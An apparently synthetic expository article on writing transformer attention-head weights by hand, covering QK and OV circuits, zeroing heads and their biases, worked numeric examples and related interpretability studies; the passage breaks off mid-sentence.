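# Building transformers with hand-specified weights to study single attention heads

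## What an attention head computes, and what it means to write its weights by hand

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that fill its matrices. Normally a procedure called gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly changing each one slightly so that the network makes fewer errors on a body of data. The trained network works, but people can't tell how from the weights alone. In a very small transformer, a person can instead write the weights directly, with no training, and so know the reason for each number before the model runs.

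Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Each layer usually contains several heads running in parallel, and their effects are hard to tell apart in a trained network. If we write one head's matrices by hand and set the other heads to zero, any information that moves between positions must have moved through that head.

### From text to logits

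Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row for each vocabulary entry, and a token's row is its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. Attention has no built-in access to token order, so *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, adds a second vector to each embedding to mark its position. Some later designs use position only where the heads compare tokens.

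The sum of these vectors is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector the model holds at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

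After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The products are the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Since each component adds to the stream and $W_U$ is a plain matrix multiplication, the logits are also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that this sum has one term for the embedding, one for each head, and one for each feed-forward layer if the model has any. We can therefore calculate how much one head directly raised the logit of a particular token.

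### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row of $d$ numbers. The head has a width $d_h$, usually much smaller than $d$, and three matrices of size $d \times d_h$ that turn each $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

To find out how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the head computes an attention score, the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the head width. Softmax over all the scores for position $i$ then gives the attention pattern, a set of weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one:

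$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(s_{ij})$$

Before the softmax, a causal mask replaces the score with minus infinity for every $j$ later than $i$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask matters most in training, where the model predicts the next token at every position at once and could otherwise copy the answer from the next position.

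What remains is to move something. The head averages the values using the attention pattern as weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ of size $d_h \times d$ to bring it back to full width, and adds it to the stream:

$$x_i' = x_i + \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

A small case makes this concrete. Let $d = 4$ and $d_h = 2$, and let the stream at three positions hold $x_1 = (1,0,0,0)$, $x_2 = (0,1,0,0)$ and $x_3 = (1,1,0,0)$. Choose

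$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&1\\0&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\\0&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the third position, the query is $(2,1)$. The three keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the dot products are 2, 1 and 3. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives scores of 1.41, 0.71 and 2.12, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576. In this example the values equal the keys, so their weighted average is $(0.860, 0.716)$. The output matrix puts these numbers into the third and fourth places, which were empty, and the stream at position 3 becomes $(1, 1, 0.860, 0.716)$.

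Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ to help training, but the division matters little in a hand-written model. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so in a head of width 64 a typical score has a magnitude of about 8. They suspected that scores this large push softmax to a point where almost all the weight sits on one position and the gradients nearly vanish. Someone writing weights by hand needs no gradients and often wants attention concentrated on one position. They can achieve this by multiplying $W_Q$ by a constant large enough to outweigh the division.

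### Four matrices that act as two

The queries and keys never appear on their own in the result. They appear only in the product

$$q_i k_j^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

and so the scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the QK matrix, $W_Q W_K^\top$. The same goes for the other pair. Moving $W_O$ inside the sum turns the head's output into $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, in which only the OV matrix, $W_V W_O$, occurs. Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this split. (They write vectors as columns, so their versions read $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$.) The QK matrix alone determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix alone determines what it writes once it attends somewhere.

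"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating a head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, separately from its OV circuit, which determines what it outputs from the tokens it attends to. If you run an attention-only model once, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity was in the patterns.

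The split limits what any single head can do, including one designed by hand. What a head writes depends on the token it attends to and on how strongly it attends, but not otherwise on the token it attends from. Elhage and colleagues found the consequences in trained one-layer models. If a single head, attending back to "keep", raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it can't favor "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at".

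Both combined matrices are $d \times d$, but the rank of each, the number of independent directions it can carry, is at most $d_h$, because everything passes through only $d_h$ numbers. In the example above both have rank 2, and no choice of weights would let the head copy three independent numbers from one position to another. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had twelve heads of width 64 in a stream of width 768, so the OV matrix has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. Multiplying the pairs out helps in understanding a head but is inefficient for running it, because at those sizes the two products hold six times as many numbers as the four original matrices.

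### Many settings of the weights, one head

If only the products matter, different matrices with the same products give the same head. Take any rotation $R$ of the $d_h$-dimensional space in which queries and keys live, and apply it to both matrices. A rotation times its own transpose is the identity, so

$$(W_Q R)(W_K R)^\top = W_Q R R^\top W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

and every score stays as it was. In the example, a quarter turn changes the query at position 3 from $(2,1)$ to $(-1,2)$ and the keys to $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. The dot products are still 2, 1 and 3.

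Rotations are only part of this freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $M$ leaves the head's output unchanged. So does replacing $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1} W_O$. The simplest case is doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$. Rotary position embedding, a common design, narrows the choice of $M$ for $W_Q$ and $W_K$. It encodes position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on its position, and a further arbitrary rotation can interfere with that. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rescaling still works in such models, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ can still be transformed with any invertible $M$.

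A single entry of $W_Q$ has no meaning by itself, and neither does the overall size of $W_Q$. Someone writing a head by hand will pick the version full of zeros and ones because it is easy to check, but the equivalent versions behave identically, and nothing in particular steers training towards that one. A hand-written head should therefore be compared with a trained one through their QK and OV matrices, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats as the canonical description of a head.

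### The heads of a layer add up

Program code usually hides the fact that heads are separate. Following Vaswani and colleagues, it computes the weighted average of values for each head, call it $z^h$, lays these side by side in one long row, and multiplies that row by one large output matrix. Their model had eight heads of width 64, which makes a row of 512. But cut the large matrix into horizontal blocks, one per head, and the multiplication falls apart into a sum:

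$$\begin{pmatrix} z^1 & z^2 & \cdots & z^H \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{pmatrix} = z^1 W_O^1 + z^2 W_O^2 + \cdots + z^H W_O^H$$

The long version gives the same result and runs faster on hardware. Within a layer, no head's output depends on any other head's, and the order of the heads doesn't matter. Because the outputs are summed, the boundary between heads is also a little arbitrary. Two heads with the same QK matrix, one with 30% of an OV matrix and the other with 70%, together produce the same output as one head with the whole OV matrix.

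### What hand-built models leave out

Most hand-built models lack some parts of a full transformer, and layer normalization is usually the first part left out. It rescales each vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the vector enters a layer. This keeps training stable, but in a model that nobody trains it mostly just complicates the choice of weights by changing the values they act on. For example, a stream vector of eight places with two 1s and six 0s has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so normalization turns each 1 into 1.732 and each 0 into −0.577. Omitting normalization takes less away from the theory than it may seem to, because everything in the operation except the division by the standard deviation can be merged into the neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

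Biases, the constants a layer adds after multiplying by its weights, are even easier to leave out. If one coordinate of the stream always holds a 1, an ordinary weight that multiplies it can serve as a bias. Ferrando and colleagues note that several recent trained models, including Llama, have no biases in their attention matrices.

Dropping the feed-forward layers is a much bigger step. These layers (also called MLP layers) process each position separately, with a non-linear function in the middle. They move nothing between positions, so a study of how heads move information can leave them out. Elhage and colleagues said they also omitted these layers because they had had far less success understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

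### Where the practice comes from

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published their framework and a set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread website on 22 December 2021. The exercises ask the reader to write down individual weights for attention heads. The first combines two heads that each attend one token back to fetch information from two tokens back. The residual stream has width 16 and each head has width 4. Later exercises build up to heads that continue a repeated passage of text. The stated purpose was self-discipline, since having to fill in every parameter is a way to make sure no confusion goes unnoticed. In the answers, Elhage and colleagues give what they consider the most straightforward matrices and note that a rotated pair of matrices would work equally well.

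*Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, which appeared at about the same time under the name MadHatter, describes a more ambitious project. MadHatter had worked on it intermittently in spare time for roughly a year and a half, according to an earlier *Teaser*. The project aimed to do actual language tasks without gradient descent: translating English to French on a toy set of about 150 sentences, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones on a couple of hundred, and scoring sentiment (with an older, recurrent type of network). In one head of the grammar model, an adjective attends to a noun that it could modify, and the head then marks the adjective as "licensed". The head marks "red" in "She saw a red apple" but not in "She saw a red", and later layers can use the difference. MadHatter merged the value and output matrices into one, used a large constant instead of dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$,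 and kept the feed-forward layers, having found them crucial for anything complex.

The motive here was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. MadHatter argued that someone who understood a language model in every detail could predict misunderstandings that arise from the ambiguity of language. A commenter replied that hand-written rules for language have a long history, and that the field had concluded they are not enough without some learning from data. That seems a fair objection to the project as a route to capable models. It is a weaker objection to writing weights by hand to learn how the parts work, which was the only aim of the Anthropic exercises.

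Theia Vogel (2023) had the same aim in *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*. To learn what queries, keys and values each contribute, Vogel spent an evening assigning every weight of a one-head model that continues the sequence "aabaab…". Vogel removed layer normalization and the feed-forward layer and kept only the output bias.

Since then, researchers have developed more techniques, and some use programs that compile readable code into weights. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) collected constructions from many papers into recipes in *The Transformer Cookbook*, because the subject was hard for newcomers to learn. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a model that uses two attention layers and a stream seven numbers wide to multiply numbers. It too has no layer normalization or feed-forward layers.

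## Switching off every head but one

Each head in a layer adds its output to the residual stream separately, so a person can switch one off without disturbing the rest. To do this, they can set the head's $W_V$ or $W_O$ to zero, but not just $W_Q$ or $W_K$, because the head would then still run and attend equally to every visible position.

### What each zero does

Setting either $W_V$ or $W_O$ to zero switches off a head, because either change makes the OV matrix zero. If $W_V$ is zero, every value is a zero vector, and so is any weighted average of the values. If $W_O$ is zero, the head averages the values as usual, but the final multiplication turns the result into zeros. In both cases the head still has an attention pattern, but it adds nothing to the residual stream.

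If $W_Q$ is zero, every query is a zero vector and its dot product with any key is 0. A zero $W_K$ has the same effect from the other side. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so position $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to each of the $i$ positions it can see, and the head writes

$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} x_j W_V W_O$$

A head with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ set to zero outputs the average of what it would have written for each position separately. Yang and colleagues include this uniform average among their recipes. They use an identity matrix for $W_V$, so each position receives the mean of the stream up to that point. For a layer that changes nothing, they set $W_V$ to zero as well.

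The three-token example from the previous section shows the difference. Its values are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the head writes two numbers into the third and fourth places of the stream:

| Position | Head intact | $W_Q$ or $W_K$ zero | $W_V$ or $W_O$ zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.330, 0.670) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.860, 0.716) | (0.667, 0.667) | (0, 0) |

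Setting $W_Q$ to zero changes the attention weights at position 3 from 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576 to a third each, but the output stays fairly close to the original. Nothing changes at position 1, because the softmax of a single score is always 1.

A head's attention weights must sum to one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a head therefore can't lower them all at once, even when no token in the context is very relevant. The only way to switch off a head is through its OV matrix.

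A head with uniform attention can still be useful. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a transformer trained on transitive inference (inferring A > C from A > B and B > C) ended up with almost exactly uniform attention across 1,000 examples. The paper's analysis of a simplified model had already shown that uniform weights are favourable for this task.

### Biases left behind

Many trained transformers add biases to their queries, keys and values, and zeroing only the weight matrices leaves these biases in place. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) gives the head's contribution from a token $x$, with a value bias, as $(xW_V + b_V)W_O$. Zeroing $W_V$ leaves $b_V W_O$. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head adds exactly this vector at every position, whatever the text. Zeroing $W_O$ removes it.

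The layer's output bias does not belong to any one head, so it has to be set to zero separately. Elhage and colleagues note that biases in an attention-only model mostly amount to biases on the logits. A bias left nonzero makes some tokens more likely at every position, but it does not move information between positions.

A leftover query bias can do more damage. Written out in full, the dot product of a query and a key has four terms:

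$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q b_K^\top$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they shift all the scores for position $i$ equally and don't change the softmax output. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) concludes from the same expansion that the key bias is always unnecessary. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) also prove the key bias redundant and argue that the value bias matters more than the query bias.

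The second term does depend on $j$. If $W_Q$ is zero and $b_Q$ isn't, the head attends according to the content of the keys alone. Suppose the example head has a query bias of $(2,0)$ and someone zeroes $W_Q$. The scores at position 3 become 1.41, 0 and 1.41, and the weights 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446, which is far from uniform. Zeroing $W_K$ would have given uniform attention even with both biases in place, because the second term contains $W_K$. (Rotary position embedding complicates this, as a trained model will show below.)

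### Finding one head's slice

Code usually holds all the heads of a layer in shared matrices. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) describes the standard layout, in which the full $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ consist of one block per head, placed side by side. With row vectors, head $h$ occupies a band of columns in these three matrices and the band of rows with the same numbers in $W_O$. Someone building a model from nothing can start with zeros and fill in one band:

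```python
import numpy as np

H, d_h, d = 4, 4, 16        # heads, head width, stream width
keep = 2                    # heads are numbered from 0

W_Q, W_K, W_V = (np.zeros((d, H * d_h)) for _ in range(3))
W_O = np.zeros((H * d_h, d))

s = slice(keep * d_h, (keep + 1) * d_h)    # places 8 to 11
W_Q[:, s] = my_Q            # my_Q, my_K, my_V: d rows, d_h columns
W_K[:, s] = my_K
W_V[:, s] = my_V
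W_O[s, :] = my_O            # my_O: d_h rows, d columns
```

In a model whose matrices are already full, the same slice marks what to spare:

```python
others = np.ones(H * d_h, dtype=bool)
others[s] = False

W_V[:, others] = 0
b_V[others] = 0
W_O[others, :] = 0
```

The last line would be enough on its own, but the other two make the zeros easier to see when someone inspects the weights later. PyTorch's linear layers store the transpose of these matrices, so a band of columns here is a band of rows there, and vice versa. Slicing along the wrong axis is an easy mistake to miss because the full matrices are usually square, so it raises no error. It removes part of every head instead of three whole heads.

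### The rest of the layer

A feed-forward layer with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, computes $\text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$ and adds the result to the stream. Setting $W_2$ and $b_2$ to zero switches the layer off. If only $W_1$ is zero, the layer still adds $\text{ReLU}(b_1)W_2 + b_2$ at every position, which is a constant like the leftover attention biases.

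Layer normalization causes a different problem, because its effect on each number depends on all the others in the vector. In the example, the stream at position 3 is $(1,1,0,0)$ before the head acts, and normalization turns it into $(1,1,-1,-1)$. After the head has written, the stream is $(1, 1, 0.860, 0.716)$, with mean 0.894 and standard deviation 0.118, so the normalized vector is $(0.90, 0.90, -0.29, -1.51)$. The first two normalized numbers fell from 1 to 0.90 even though the head added nothing to those places, and the fourth fell from −1 to −1.51 even though the head added 0.716 there.

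If a model needs layer normalization, a careful choice of encoding reduces the problems that normalization causes. Yang and colleagues represent "false" as the pair $(+1,-1)$ and "true" as $(-1,+1)$. Both pairs have mean 0 and variance 1, so a residual stream made of such pairs passes through normalization unchanged. A head that turns false into true has to add $(-2,+2)$. It must also put nearly all its attention on one position, since an average of the two encodings has a smaller variance and normalization would rescale the whole vector.

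### Why isolate a head

In a one-layer model with no normalization, no leftover biases and one working head, the logits at position $i$ are

$$x_i W_U + \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} x_j\Big) W_V W_O W_U$$

The first term uses only the current position. The head computes the rest, which can be checked with a pocket calculator, so a full explanation of the head has to predict the numbers. Suppose the unembedding reads the third place of the stream as the logit for "red" and the fourth as the logit for "blue". "The head attends mostly to its own position" is true of position 3, but it doesn't predict either logit. In a full explanation, "red" gains 0.860 because positions 1 and 3 both carry a 1 in the relevant place and together receive 0.284 + 0.576 of the attention. If the model printed 0.85, that explanation would contain an error.

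This test is rarely as clean in trained networks, where researchers usually remove a head and measure what gets worse. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) write that interpreting the result this way assumes that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present. They say this assumption often fails because heads interact through the residual stream, layer normalization ties them together, and later components compensate for a missing one. Two heads that do the same job can each look unimportant when removed alone. A model with one working head and nothing after it has none of these complications.

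Isolating a head also helps with a long argument about whether attention patterns explain a model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng recount experiments from 2019 in which Jain and Wallace found very different patterns that gave the same predictions, and in which Serrano and Smith removed heavily attended tokens with little effect. Setting $W_O$ to zero in a hand-built model shows how this can happen, because the pattern stays the same but no longer has any effect. A milder version occurs in real models. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* cites a 2020 finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that frequent tokens often receive high attention weights, while the vectors the head takes from them are small.

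### The charge of circularity

One objection is that a person who writes the weights learns only what they put in. This is right in that a hand-written copying head is no evidence that training produces copying heads.

Writing a head that copies by hand shows that a head of that width can copy. Attempts that can't succeed are often more informative. Anyone who tries to write a single head that promotes "in mind" and "at bay" without also promoting "in bay" and "at mind" will soon see why it can't be done. Yang and colleagues value constructions for similar reasons, as a way to see which problems transformers can solve, which mechanisms they might use and where their limits lie. A model with known weights can also be used to check whether interpretability tools give the right answers.

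The objection also assumes that people know what they put into the model. Suppose someone wants a head to copy a neighbouring token if it matches the current one and otherwise do nothing. A natural first attempt is to give matching tokens a high score and all others a score of zero. When nothing matches, all the scores are equal, so the head outputs an average of the values at every position it can attend to. The builder expected no output, so this result shows that they misunderstood softmax. Running the model tests the builder's understanding because the result doesn't depend on what they believed.

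The usual repair is to give the head a harmless token to attend to. Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, did this for one of their heads, which compares neighbouring tokens. They put a blank token of zeros at the start of each sequence. Leaving aside noise and overall scaling, their QK matrix gives this token a score of 1.5 and the neighbour a score of 1, then adds 1 if the neighbour's state matches the current one and subtracts 1 if it differs. A matching neighbour therefore scores 2, a differing one scores 0, and more distant tokens score at most 1. As a result, the head attends to the neighbour if it matches and to the blank token if it doesn't.

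### One head, or random neighbours

Zeroing the other heads keeps the remaining head as narrow as it would be in a multi-head model. By convention, the head width is the stream width divided by the number of heads. With a stream of 16 numbers, four heads each have width 4, while a single head would have width 16. The wider head's OV matrix could copy the whole stream vector at once, without the bottleneck that real heads have, and its scores would need dividing by 4 instead of 2. A one-head model with the width kept at 4 would behave identically, but zeroing leaves room to add a second head later. Head width matters less for theoretical work, and Yang and colleagues use single-head layers throughout because one head can emulate several.

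Another option is to leave the other heads with random weights, as Tiberi and colleagues did in one experiment. Their model classified sequences of 30 noisy tokens. A two-state chain generated each sequence, switching states at each step with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and the model had to tell which. The model had two layers with two heads each, which makes four paths from input to output, one for each combination of a first-layer and a second-layer head. The researchers chose the QK matrices of one head in each layer and drew those of the other heads at random. The model learned its value weights from 100 examples. It was simpler than a real transformer because it had no residual connections and its second layer computed attention from the original input.

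The chosen first-layer head is the one with the blank token, and the chosen second-layer head attends uniformly. Together they roughly count how often the chain stayed in the same state. Tiberi and colleagues called this a good guess but didn't claim it was provably good. On its own, this path reached about 94% accuracy, while each of the other three paths alone stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

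Of the three paths that looked equally useless on their own, two interfered with the good path when combined with it, and the third made it more robust to noise. Tiberi and colleagues suspected that the random head in the third path was just a noisy version of uniform attention. They repeated the experiment with an exactly uniform head in its place and got the same kind of result.

The effect of the harmful paths depended on the network's width. Learning the value weights suppressed them at width 10 but not at width 1,000, where the full network did worse than the good path alone. A model written entirely by hand involves no learning, so nothing would suppress the interference from random heads. Random heads are useful for testing whether a design still works despite interference, but setting the other heads to zero is a better way to find out what one head does.

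### Zeroing queries and keys in a trained model

"Removing" a head from a trained network can mean several things. Kadem and Zheng describe zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, and mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset so that later layers don't receive unusual input. Zeroing the query and key weights is different because the head still produces output, but its attention weights no longer depend on the input.

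An early example is *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (2019)*, which studied BERT, a trained language model. In one layer at a time, the study filled $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with zeros and replaced $W_V$ with the identity matrix, then measured how well the layer's vectors predicted brain activity. Predictions from deep layers other than the last got worse. To the researchers' surprise, predictions from shallow layers got better for contexts of up to 25 words.

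In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) applied the idea to individual heads to find which ones help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and 504 sentence pairs for which people had rated how related the two uses of a word were. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word. Their score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that these distances explain. It reached 0.15 in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and 0.524 in one with 410 million.

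In the small model, two heads in layer 3 attended more to the disambiguating word as $R^2$ rose during training. Head 2 ended up giving that word an average weight of 0.76. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase such as "kind of" before the noun, head 1 still attended to the disambiguating word, but head 2 mostly attended to "of". Head 2 seems to depend heavily on position, although it did attend more strongly to disambiguating words than to preceding words in general.

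At each checkpoint, they then zeroed $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in head 1, in head 2, and in both. They did the same to heads 3 and 4 of the same layer as controls, in case any change to that layer would do harm. In a second version, they reset the heads' query and key weights to their values at the first step of training.

| Model and change | Extra fall in $R^2$, compared with control heads | Extra loss as a share of the intact model's $R^2$ |
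|---|---|---|
| 14M, zeros | 0.03 | 21 points |
| 14M, weights from step 1 | 0.05 | 33 points |
| 410M, zeros | 0.001 | 0.7 points (p = 0.05) |
| 410M, weights from step 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 points |

The figures are regression estimates over all the checkpoints, for layer 3 in the small model and averaged over layers in the large one. Rivière and Trott tested six heads in the large model, each against a control from the same layer, and found no effect in the best-performing layer. The large model has 16 times as many heads as the small one, and they suggest that several of them may overlap in function.

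The result for the small model is good evidence that selective attention in these two heads matters. It doesn't measure everything the heads contribute, because they kept their value and output weights. In a five-token sentence, uniform attention would still give the disambiguating word a weight of 0.2.

It is also uncertain whether the attention was uniform. Pythia models have query and key biases as well as rotary position embedding. Rotation alone would keep the attention uniform, since a rotated zero vector is still zero. But if the biases stayed in place, each score would be the dot product of two rotated biases, $(b_Q R_i)(b_K R_j)^\top$, where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rotations for the two positions. This varies with the distance between the positions, and softmax doesn't cancel it. An ablated head would then favour certain distances in every sentence, which matters because the disambiguating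 word always came directly before the noun in these sentences. The control heads don't rule this out, because each head has its own biases. Rivière and Trott describe zeroing the two matrices but don't mention the biases or report the resulting attention patterns. Printing the ablated heads' patterns for a few sentences would show whether they were uniform.

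## Writing the query and key matrices so that the head looks where it should

A head with $W_Q$ or $W_K$ set to zero spreads its attention evenly. To direct the attention, a person has to choose these matrices so that the right position scores clearly higher than the rest. The easiest way is to decide which query-key pairs should score high, write those scores as a QK matrix, and then split it into $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

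Most of the examples below use a stream $x_i = (t_i, p_i)$, where $t_i$ is a one-hot code for the token and $p_i$ is a one-hot code for the position. A one-hot code is a vector of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that token or position. The constant $c$ is the score of a full match after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, so $W_Q$ includes a factor of $c\sqrt{d_h}$.

### A fixed number of steps back

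A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. For inputs of up to four tokens, it looks like this:

$$W_Q = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ S \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero blocks make the scores independent of the token. The matrix $S$ is an identity matrix with its ones moved one place to the left, so the query at position 3 has its 1 in the second place, where the key at position 2 also has its 1. That key scores $c$ with this query, and every other key scores 0. Moving the ones another place to the left gives a head that attends two positions back. Position 1 has a query of zeros, but it can attend only to itself.

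Yang and colleagues give a more general version, in which part of the stream holds the one-hot code of the position the head should attend to. $W_Q$ copies that part into the query, and $W_K$ copies each position's own code into the key. Each token can therefore have a different target.

This pattern needs a wide head because $S$ has rank $N-1$ for $N$ positions, so a head of width 64 can implement it exactly for at most 65 positions. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the one-hot codes with nearly orthogonal random vectors, so that the width only has to grow with the logarithm of $N$. This doesn't help for short inputs. If the dot products may be off by up to a quarter, their formula gives a width of about 1,460 for 1,000 positions, more than the one-hot code uses, but only about 2,790 for a million.

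### Turning sines and cosines

The original transformer encodes position as pairs of a cosine and a sine, $(\cos \alpha i, \sin \alpha i)$, with a different speed $\alpha$ for each pair. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* pictures the pairs as the hands of clocks that run at different speeds. To find the previous position, the query turns each hand back by one step:

$$W_Q = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

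These are the blocks for one pair. The query at position $i$ becomes a multiple of $(\cos\alpha(i-1), \sin\alpha(i-1))$, and its score with position $j$ is $c\cos(\alpha(i-1-j))$, which is highest at $j = i-1$. Without the turn, the head would attend to its own position. The exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread start with that head and then add the turn, using two pairs in a head of width 4.

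One pair is rarely enough. At one radian per token, the position six tokens before the target scores $0.96c$, close to the target's $c$, because the hand has almost completed a full turn. In *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, MadHatter says that no clock goes all the way round, but the post's code runs the fastest clock at this speed, so it completes a turn every 6.3 tokens. Adding a second, slower pair at 0.1 radians per token widens the gap, so that the target scores $2c$ and its closest competitor within 50 tokens scores $1.79c$. At 63 tokens both hands have almost completed whole turns and the gap shrinks to $0.014c$, so longer inputs need still slower clocks.

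### Matching content

For a head that attends to copies of the current token, the query and key matrices both read the token code, not the position. The QK matrix is then $c$ times the identity in the token block, so a pair of equal tokens scores $c$.

The current token always matches itself. In the sequence "A B C A", the last A gives half its attention to the first A and half to its own position. The Transformer Circuits Thread exercises correct this by adding the position code to the queries and keys with a negative weight $\beta$:

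$$W_Q = c\sqrt{d_h}\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & -\beta I \end{pmatrix}$$

An earlier copy of the token still scores $c$, but the current position now scores $c(1-\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the head's attention to the current position, but it also changes where the head attends when there is no earlier copy. In that case, if $\beta$ is below 1, the current position has the highest score and the head attends to it. If $\beta$ is 1, all scores are 0 and attention is uniform. If $\beta$ is above 1, the head spreads its attention over all the other positions.

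A $\beta$ of 0.5 leaves the same margin in both cases. With $c = 12$, the last token of "A B C A" gives 99.8% of its attention to the first A, and the last token of "A B C D" gives 99.3% to itself. The exercises use sine and cosine position encodings, so the penalty also lowers the scores of neighbouring positions. At one radian per token, the previous position's score drops 54% as much as the current one's.

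### A token to attend to when nothing matches

Falling back on the current position is only harmless if the head writes nothing useful from there. A safer default is a special token at the start of every input, like Tiberi and colleagues' blank token. It is often called BOS, for "beginning of sequence". With one-hot codes, this default takes one extra column in the token block of the QK matrix. For the tokens BOS, A, B and C, with query tokens as rows and key tokens as columns, the scores are

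$$\begin{pmatrix} c/2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ c/2 & c & 0 & 0 \\ c/2 & 0 & c & 0 \\ c/2 & 0 & 0 & c \end{pmatrix}$$

Every query scores $c/2$ with BOS, which is $c/2$ below a real match and $c/2$ above any other token. A $\beta$ of 1 lowers the current position's score to 0, so the head attends to an earlier copy of the current token if there is one and to BOS otherwise.

It is easy to forget that a token with a zero query attends equally to every token it can see. A worked example on the blog Fruit of Preterition, which GPT-5 drafted and the blogger checked and edited, builds a head for the rule "if the current token is A, predict B". Only A has a nonzero query. The example assumes, for simplicity, that all other attention goes to BOS and does nothing, but its matrices don't make this happen. In the input "BOS A X", X has a zero query, so it attends equally to all three tokens and receives a third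 of the prediction of B.

### How large the scores must be

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so a head's precision depends on the gap between the target's score and the others. Suppose a position can see $n$ positions, the target scores $s + D$, and the other $n-1$ all score $s$. The common factor $e^s$ cancels, and the target's weight is

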